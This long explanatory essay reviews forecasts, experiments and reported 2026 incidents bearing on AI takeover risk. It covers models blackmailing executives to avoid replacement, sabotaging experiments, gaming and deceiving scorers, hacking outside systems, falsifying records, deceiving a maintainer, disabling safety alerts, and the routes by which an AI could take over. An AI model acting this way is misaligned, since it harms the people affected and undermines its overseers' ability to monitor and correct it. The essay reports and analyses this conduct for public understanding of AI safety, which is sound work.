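Another question was whether an AI would, without being asked, write software that was better at writing AI and deploy it without permission. In the two case studies from August 2026, agents couldn't do open-ended AI research, which is weak evidence that this is still some way off. America's average economic growth in 2026 also makes the 4% target harder to reach, since later years would have to make up the difference. But the growth question was one of those whose answer wouldn't have changed either group's median forecast.

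### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and a world in which people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10 (the figure for 2020 to 2022 was about 5.7). The harm could come from misuse or accidents as well as misaligned AI.

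| When one of these outcomes first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row shows that the median sceptic gave AI a 30% chance of doing severe harm within a thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave it 40%. Several sceptics objected to being called sceptics, since they thought even a 1% risk of extinction was high.

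The two groups still expected very different futures, although both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. When FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the median answer was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group. Three sceptics said never. In follow-up calls and written explanations, sceptics said that some important tasks might still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor make similar arguments about a much shorter period.

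The groups also differed about which harms to expect this century. The concerned group put the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction at 12%, while the sceptics put it at about 0.02%. "Intentionally" covers both a malicious AI and an indifferent one that kills people as a means to something else, so the figure doesn't measure how much the concerned group worried about malice. The sceptics gave a higher median chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, of people deliberately using AI to make life miserable, for example through a global surveillance state.

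The thousand-year totals are therefore close partly because they combine different dangers at different times. A government deciding what to do this decade would still get very different advice from the two groups. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, so the agreement is better evidence of what the forecasters believe than of what will happen.

### Why the disagreement lasted

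Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results, including Scott Alexander, had suspected that superforecasters hadn't spent long enough with the arguments for worrying about AI. The new study makes that less likely. At the end, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments was close to what the opponents had written. But people can repeat an argument without grasping why others find it persuasive, and a few participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

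If the groups had disagreed mainly because they expected different things to happen by 2030, agreeing on those events should have brought their forecasts together. The cruxes' small scores are also evidence against that explanation, though FRI didn't ask what people would think if several surprising events happened at once.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement comes from assumptions that have little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other species, including many large mammals, after humans arrived. One concerned forecaster went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that our ancestors' effect on other human species was less bleak than the forecaster had thought.

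A reader of FRI's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned side left out one of its arguments, that humanity's *survival* would require many things to go right. The sceptics had made the same kind of argument about *extinction*, which they thought would require many things to go wrong. Suppose that an outcome needs five independent things to happen, each with a 50% chance. The chance of all five is about 3%, so the risk of extinction is about 3% if extinction needs all five and about 97% if survival does. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than they are.

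Other readers argued about who should bear the burden of proof. One thought that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while sceptics could just point out that nothing like this had ever happened. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests an argument is weak. That challenge is fair, but most of those records come from questions about the next year or two. A third reader asked whether the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects, and suggested that if it does so only about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to.

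More evidence about AI could help with two substantive disagreements, though it may not settle what counts as an extraordinary claim. The first is about what goals advanced AI systems would have. A sceptic called Gus put the chance that a superintelligence would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other sceptics would find that high, whereas many in the concerned group expected most goals to give such a system a reason to get rid of people. The second is about how much power a superintelligence would have. Sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard, especially without much better robots, but some concerned participants thought an AI would not need robots because it could work through computers or bribe and blackmail people.

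## Whether advanced AI would act against people

One disagreement that remained after FRI's project was about what goals advanced AI would have. Nobody can examine a superintelligence, but researchers can study when today's models harm people and try to find out why. A single harmful act is weak evidence of motive, because malice, indifference, instructions and mistakes can all lead to the same act.

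Changing the situation helps to show why an AI caused harm. If the harm stops when the AI has nothing to gain from it, the harm was probably a means to something else. If it stops when nobody asks for it, the AI was following instructions, and if it stops once the AI has the facts, it was probably a mistake. Malice would be harm that continues when it serves no other purpose. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This is useful evidence, but the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the behaviour.

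### Models that began to sound evil

The closest thing to malice that researchers have observed is *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes.

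How often this happened depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a higher rate, about 50%, for the newer GPT-4.1. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the malicious answers largely disappeared. Apparently, the model had learned more from what the code implied about someone who would supply it without a warning than from the code itself.

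Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI and found that training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also produced it. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it promoted something illegal or unethical. The suggestion to rob a bank therefore counts, although it expresses no hostility to humanity, and models voiced hostile aims less often than they gave misaligned answers.

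The leading explanation is that language models learn to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains, and that training on bad examples pushes a model towards the sort of character who would have given them. Wang and colleagues looked for this character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. One component, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some models rewarded for wrong answers.

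Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar components in four openly available models back to web documents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Throughout a model's training on bad examples, Nadaf blocked the part of its activity associated with reckless speakers. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size made no difference. But Nadaf tested only one fairly small model, and the blocking also stopped it from learning the narrow task. In that model, code labelled as course material led to at least as many misaligned answers as unlabelled code, so the original contrast didn't reappear.

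Other researchers doubt that a single, consistent villain persona explains all the harmful behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of bad data. Of the versions that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to play an evil character became strongly misaligned, while models trained on incorrect advice hardly did, unlike the models OpenAI trained on such advice.

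*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment partly changes a model's internal representation of what is true, whereas ordinary role-play barely changes it, so misaligned behavior may be more than an act.

Emergent misalignment weakens the argument that training is unlikely to produce hatred by chance, since a model gains nothing by telling a stranger to commit a crime. But the hostility consisted mostly of single replies to questions, from models that researchers had deliberately trained on bad examples. Wang and colleagues also used about 200 harmless examples to remove it from the model trained on flawed code. A malicious superintelligence would have to keep the same aim through months of planning, and these experiments didn't test whether a model would do that.

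Wang and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, which is closer to what might go wrong in a company's normal training. The model didn't become broadly malicious, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

### Agents facing replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes what 16 models from several developers did when they were about to be replaced. Each model played an AI that handled email for a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive would replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In the main version, its instructions also told it to promote American interests, which the company no longer wanted to put first. In a separate experiment, a model that did not face replacement could leak defence blueprints to a rival company that shared its goal.

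Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. These are the results for six of the 16:

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflicting goals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

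Anthropic also ran versions with no threat to the model and no conflict with its goals. In these, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked information once. That is good evidence against malice, since a system that wanted to hurt Kyle could have used the affair anyway. In the other versions, some models acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it, so in those cases at least it wasn't an innocent mistake.

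The results for replacement alone are harder to explain. According to the emails, the new model would have exactly the same priorities, so Alex didn't need to survive for its work to continue. Some models distrusted this assurance, some assumed that losing them must be bad for the company, and others asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes. Models were also trained on many stories about machines that resist being switched off, and may have partly imitated them.

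In a more extreme version, Kyle was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call for help. Most of the ten models tested canceled it at least some of the time. The rates ranged from about zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 94% for DeepSeek-R1.

Critics could fairly call these scenarios contrived, and Anthropic used that word for the server room scenario. Its researchers had written the emails so that harm seemed to be the only way for the model to protect its goals, and had revised them repeatedly until two Claude models misbehaved more. The rates therefore don't show how often an AI in a real office would resort to blackmail. A commentary on the study, *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, defends this kind of test because even an artificial case can disprove the claim that safety training has made a model incapable of some acts. Explicit instructions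 didn't eliminate the behavior either, as telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

The models might also have noticed that the situation was fake and played along. To check this, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test. Across 500 runs, it blackmailed Kyle 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was a test. We would expect the reverse if models misbehaved only because they thought nothing was at stake. But Anthropic couldn't verify that the model believed its own statements, and the model called the situation real in only about a fifth of the runs.

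### Newer models and newer failures

In 2025 Anthropic knew of no case like this outside a simulation. One has since happened, though it involved no affair or threat of replacement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that published a personal attack on the maintainer of a piece of public software after he rejected its proposed change. According to Lynch and colleagues, the agent was trying to coerce him into changing his mind.

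In their own simulations, Lynch and colleagues used an automated tool, in which one AI stages a scenario for another, to run one scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. In the scenario, the model worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had objected to an experiment because the experiment would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one run, and the other ten models never did. Most models interfered in at least some runs but told the team, and in many runs these models complied.

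The sabotage went against the team's wishes, but its stated motive was concern for another AI. An AI could therefore act against people for moral reasons its developers never approved. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results because they had searched for situations in which particular models would fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro also suspected more often than any other model that it was being tested.

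Another of their scenarios shows how a model can do harm by following the instructions of a person with a harmful aim. A fictional company founder had paid himself $35,000 before closing the company, and asked GPT-5.5 to help him deal with his investors. In one run, it sent them a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, explained away the difference, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another run, GPT-5.5 discovered the fraud and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. Training models to obey more readily might therefore make them less likely to defy a user in this way and more likely to help with fraud.

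### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 were real, not simulated. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating them, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill, which each was supposed to take alone. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken into by the required method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the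 rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model from OpenAI.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. In fact, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read their records, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they had.

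The agents attacked because they were mistaken about the scorer. That doesn't excuse the attack, since agents recognised in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. They went ahead because they thought it would help with the cheating. This fits indifference much better than malice. For instance, an agent coordinating much of the cheating lost interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection between the company's systems and the test.

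The agents also helped one another, which simple indifference doesn't explain. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the group. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behavior. Whatever the cause, a tendency to help other agents is a problem for anyone who hopes to use some AIs to police others.

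In the records Wijk and colleagues examined, at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the account of what they had done. The intended target in the cases the researchers saw was the automated scorer, not people. They found successful falsifications in about 7% of the records, all of them small trials.

Wijk and colleagues had far more records than three people could read, so they used AI agents to search and summarise them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that this may make their account too charitable. OpenAI's description is similar. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company called the attacking agents' actions an unintended "byproduct" of trying to solve the test.

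### An agent that tried to fool a real person

Two weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, but most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

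That agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty instruction also made the exercise appear unsolvable within the rules. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything needed for the intended solution. AISI attributes the deception to persistence in completing the task. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity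 Challenges* (2026), and it resembles the behavior of the genie that Noah Smith fears.

AISI couldn't tell whether the agent knew that its targets were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, its lies were closer to moves in a game. Anthropic's later review makes that excuse less convincing. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic said in October that Mythos 5 was very hard to divert once the attack began. The model persisted even after Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real human developers.

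### Incidents disclosed since September

OpenAI published six more incidents in September under a new disclosure policy. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in one of them, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". This could suggest rebellion, but the agent could also have removed the restriction because it got in the way of a task. Four more incidents followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical, but *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) says it took months to discover or disclose them. The public record may therefore lag well behind what agents have done.

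Some incidents look more like clumsiness. In July, Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the website marked the tip as spam. Nothing in the Associated Press timeline suggests that the model was trying to mislead an investigation.

Later in October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, while working on two internal coding tasks, had weakened or turned off alerts meant to warn staff of misbehaviour. According to IANS's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI said that it had no satisfying explanation and was investigating whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. An agent may disable an alert simply because it interrupts a job, but if it did so in many unrelated jobs, it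 would be much closer to having a goal of its own.

In November, OpenAI described an agent that lost its working context and then wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the cause was safety training meant to help models resist *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI reads.

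### How well developers can correct these failures

Developers have made progress with the failures they know about. Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has reported substantial improvement on the original blackmail tests, including in its system cards, which are documents describing a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic also says that its newer models are less likely than Mythos 5 to take destructive actions. These are the company's judgements of its own products. Anthropic also published the blackmail scenarios in 2025, so good results on them may not carry over to situations nobody has thought of. In the simulations of summer 2026, more recent models failed in different ways.

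In late September, OpenAI delayed its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, even though the model was much better at completing tasks.

Researchers can also correct emergent misalignment, sometimes with very little effort, but it is less clear whether this removes it or only suppresses it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* describes a method that blocks unwanted concepts while a model learns from flawed code. In one model, the method cut the resulting misalignment roughly tenfold. Nadaf found that preventing misalignment during training worked, but three attempts to edit the model afterwards left the underlying disposition in place. A model that behaves well after such a repair might still have a hostile character that later training could bring back.

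### What would count as lasting hostility

If an AI had a lasting wish to harm people, we would expect it to give up rewards to do so, pursue the same aim in unrelated tasks, and hide that aim from people as well as from automated scorers. It might also keep the aim through retraining. None of the published incidents fits this description.

Several cases partly resemble malice. Agents in the Hugging Face attack sacrificed their own scores, but they did it to help other agents get theirs. Mythos 5 deceived a person, but it did so to finish an exercise. The models with emergent misalignment expressed hostility that served no further purpose, but lost it after a little more training. The agents that tampered with OpenAI's alerts may have a general aversion to oversight, which would be the most serious finding so far. Even that wouldn't establish malice, because a system with almost any goal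 has a reason to avoid interference.

There is much better evidence of indifference, in the limited sense that some agents understand an objection and proceed anyway. Their goals in these cases were narrow, usually to complete a task. The agents at OpenAI did try to expand their access and abilities along the way, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted, but nothing suggests that they planned to use that power after the test.

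An aim can also outlast the agent that first pursued it. At OpenAI, one agent passed its research on cheating to another that had the same task and more time. In AISI's exercise, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. OpenAI has said its agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, so the habit reappeared in new agents that had no memory of the earlier ones. If every copy of a model has the same bad habit and can continue the previous copy's work, the behaviour could persist even though no single agent has a lasting goal.

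METR wants outside investigators to find out, after every serious incident, whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances and which training led to the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Both questions were outside the scope of the investigation at OpenAI. The July attack therefore shows that hundreds of agents would break into a company for a test score, but not whether they would have stopped if someone's life had been at risk.

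## Whether an AI could take over, and what would happen to people if it did

The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't seem to have sought power for anything beyond their test. If a later system did, its success would depend on its abilities and everyone else's. What happened to people afterwards would depend much more on its goals.

Paul Christiano has written about both questions for years. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, though he says he speaks only for himself. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the text of three lectures he gave in Toronto that November, describes an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. In that situation, anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president,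 would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

### What a takeover would require

By this definition, an AI would have to overpower states, along with any AI systems working for them, and then keep its power. Bostrom called a lead large enough to do this a "decisive strategic advantage". An AI that crippled a country's power grid or killed a million people wouldn't have taken over if governments could still hunt it down.

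The AI would also need some way to act in the physical world. Its computers depend on electricity, cooling and spare parts, and for now people supply all of them. Christiano and Wiblin say AI might gain an advantage over humanity in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Noah Smith thinks robotics is too rudimentary for AI to replace people soon, but an AI that could pay, deceive or threaten people wouldn't have to replace them at first. To survive without people, it would eventually have to replace them.

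Finally, the AI would need time, because people who notice a hostile system early can disconnect it and warn others. To prevent that, it could hide its intentions, act faster than governments can respond, or make itself so useful that switching it off would be ruinous. For instance, a company that found its AI agents had taken control of its computers might hesitate to shut everything down if its business depended on the agents.

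Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. The agents ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. He says they mainly lacked the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. But the agents faced little organised resistance, and deceiving a company that isn't watching closely is much easier than defeating an army. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely shares Christiano's fears, lists several ways a more capable system might stop short of taking over. It might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or decide that the risks weren't worth it. People might also notice in time to reverse the damage.

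According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), AI would still have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding what it does and resisting shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. In October, safety researcher Paul Christiano told reporters there was "a real chance" that this would change within six to 18 months, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He said that by then people might find it very hard to defeat AI systems that wanted to fight them.

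### One superintelligence or many AGIs

A single superintelligence might take over by making plans that nobody else could understand or anticipate. Yudkowsky and Soares think the result would be about as certain as a person losing at chess to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review of their book, disputes that the outcome is so obvious. In chess, both players start with the same pieces and can see the whole board. A new superintelligence would start with almost no resources, since people control the weapons, factories and power stations. A strong chess program can give a weaker player a large head start and still win, but only up to a point. The disagreement is therefore about whether humanity's head start is too large for a superintelligence to overcome.

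AGIs at roughly human level couldn't individually outthink the best people, so they would have to rely on numbers. A developer can run as many copies of a trained model as it has chips for, and the copies don't sleep or need years of schooling. Together they might do the work of a large country's scientists, officials and soldiers. But if they conspired, every new member might give the plan away, as in a human conspiracy.

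If copies of one model share the same goals, they have less reason to betray one another than people do. The agents at OpenAI coordinated in large numbers, but they left records that investigators could read, and nearly all of them were copies of a single model trying to pass the same test. AIs from competing companies would have less in common, and some might report the others. Unless one AI pulled far ahead of the others, a takeover would require many systems to hide their intentions from people for a long time.

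The two routes could also merge, if a large group of AGIs did AI research fast enough to build a superintelligence.

### The evidence on self-improvement

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says that fully automating AI research could take several months to several years. He thinks the six months after that could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expects this would produce superintelligence.

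His forecast depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AIs are better at research, but research gets harder as the easy ideas are used up. Suppose that AIs doing research take a year to double their own productivity. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven. If each takes three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down. Even in the first case, the supply of chips and electricity and the time that experiments take would eventually limit progress, but it might go a long way before then.

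The best evidence so far on which case applies comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years' progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause.

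Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If so, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. But METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain, and thinks the overall speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

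Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. Anthropic's researchers still use it mainly as an assistant. That fits the two case studies from August in which agents failed at open-ended research.

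Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He says people might have missed the acceleration because someone who looked only at publicly released models could reasonably conclude that there had been one jump, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

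Christiano also relies on a Center for AI Safety benchmark made up of freelance jobs of about ten hours. The share that AI systems completed acceptably rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He now puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though he has little confidence in the data.

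He was also alarmed by AI's results in mathematics, which he thought had advanced more in October than in the previous decade. In his second lecture, described in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he asked what would happen if the same thing happened in machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and its experiments need more computing power, but companies are also investing far more in automating it. Progress in mathematics may still overstate what to expect in machine learning, because a computer can easily check a formal proof, whereas researchers often can't tell whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it.

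Progress can double in pace without becoming a runaway loop, and METR studied only one company. Even if the loop starts, it won't necessarily give any one AI a decisive lead. If OpenAI and Google accelerate about as much as Anthropic, the leading AI will still have rivals, although governments might fall behind all of them.

### Rivals, bottlenecks and defenders

The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years with Yudkowsky about whether an obscure AI could improve so fast that it took over the world in a weekend. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson says that research on economic growth is evidence against this. Nearly all innovation has come in small steps, spread over many industries and places, and most of the world has benefited from even the largest inventions. Humans did displace other human-like species, but he thinks this was because those species couldn't share innovations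 well.

AI companies share less than this history suggests, since their most capable models may spend months in private use before anyone outside sees them. But in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Constantin (2026) reports Christiano's claim that unskilled intruders recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. Theft would make it harder for one AI to get far ahead, but also harder for a company to pause for safety, because someone less careful might have stolen its model and carried on. Christiano therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks would take months at least.

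Physical bottlenecks are a second obstacle. Experiments take time, as Pinker's objection implies, and building a chip factory takes years. A superintelligence could at first use existing factories, but it would then depend on the people who run them. But Christiano sees no sign that progress will slow within the next four years.

Defenders would have AI as well. In 2023 Christiano was unsure whether a mix of careful and careless developers would lead to a takeover, because the careful ones could give the police and armed forces AI to use against the others. If abilities improved gradually and in public, governments might also pass effective laws before any system could take over. Anthropic's unreleased models weaken that hope, since the public may not see new abilities until months later. So does the fact that OpenAI took months to discover or disclose some of its serious incidents in 2026.

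Rival AIs protect people only if some of the strongest are on people's side. European empires fought one another for centuries, but their rivalry did not stop them from colonising other peoples. In the discussion of *AI #161 Part 2*, an issue of an AI newsletter, one participant argued that in a world with several superintelligences, the economy would change much too fast for people to stay in charge. Another replied that people could let AI run things without losing control if they kept the right to take more power back later, perhaps after improving their own abilities. That would work only if the AIs honoured the arrangement once people could no longer enforce it.

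Gradual progress and close competition make it unlikely that a single unknown AI will suddenly take over, but they do much less to prevent a group of powerful AIs from displacing people.

### What RAND found about extinction

Killing everyone is a separate task from taking over, and in some ways a harder one. In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation that advises on national security, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and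 they didn't count a disaster that left survivors able to rebuild the population.

They looked at three routes:

- *Nuclear war.* Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. There aren't enough weapons to reach everyone or ruin all the farmland.
- *Pandemics.* The team considered engineered disease a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, and communities that saw it coming would isolate themselves. An AI would have to find and kill them by some other means.
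- *Deliberate climate change.* People could adapt to ordinary warming, if necessary by moving towards the poles. Making the whole planet uninhabitable might be possible, but it would take an enormous industrial effort that went undetected by international monitoring.

ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* likewise reports that the team considered pandemics a greater extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after society collapsed. The team still couldn't rule out extinction, because nothing in physics or biology prevents the last two routes from working, and because developers might unintentionally create an AI that meets all four requirements.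 The Sociable adds that the study left open the possibility of considerable devastation short of extinction.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that the study treats extinction as something an AI would have to achieve in a single campaign while people fought back. If it took over first, it could kill the survivors over centuries, and past genocides show that those in power can kill huge numbers of people without advanced technology. This is a strong reply to the study's point about isolated communities, which are safe only while nobody has the time and means to look for them. But it assumes that the AI has already taken over and doesn't address how hard that would be.

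Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a superintelligence could invent methods the RAND team never considered. That may be true, but nobody can estimate how hard an unknown method would be to carry out. The study is better evidence about AGI at around human level than about superintelligence, because such an AGI would have to use the kinds of technology people already understand.

### What might happen to people

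A war between AI systems and governments could kill billions of people, even if the winner had no reason to kill more after winning. Alternatively, the winner might kill survivors as possible threats or take the energy they depend on, as Soares expects an indifferent superintelligence to do.

An AI could also displace people without attacking anyone. In his first lecture, Christiano named the loss of a habitable environment as one reason many people might die soon after a takeover.

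The AI might instead keep people alive. It would need human workers while robots were scarce. Later it might keep a small number of people in something like a zoo, or support a large population in comfort because it cared about them a little. It might even leave people alone to govern their own towns, with no say over anything that mattered to the AI.

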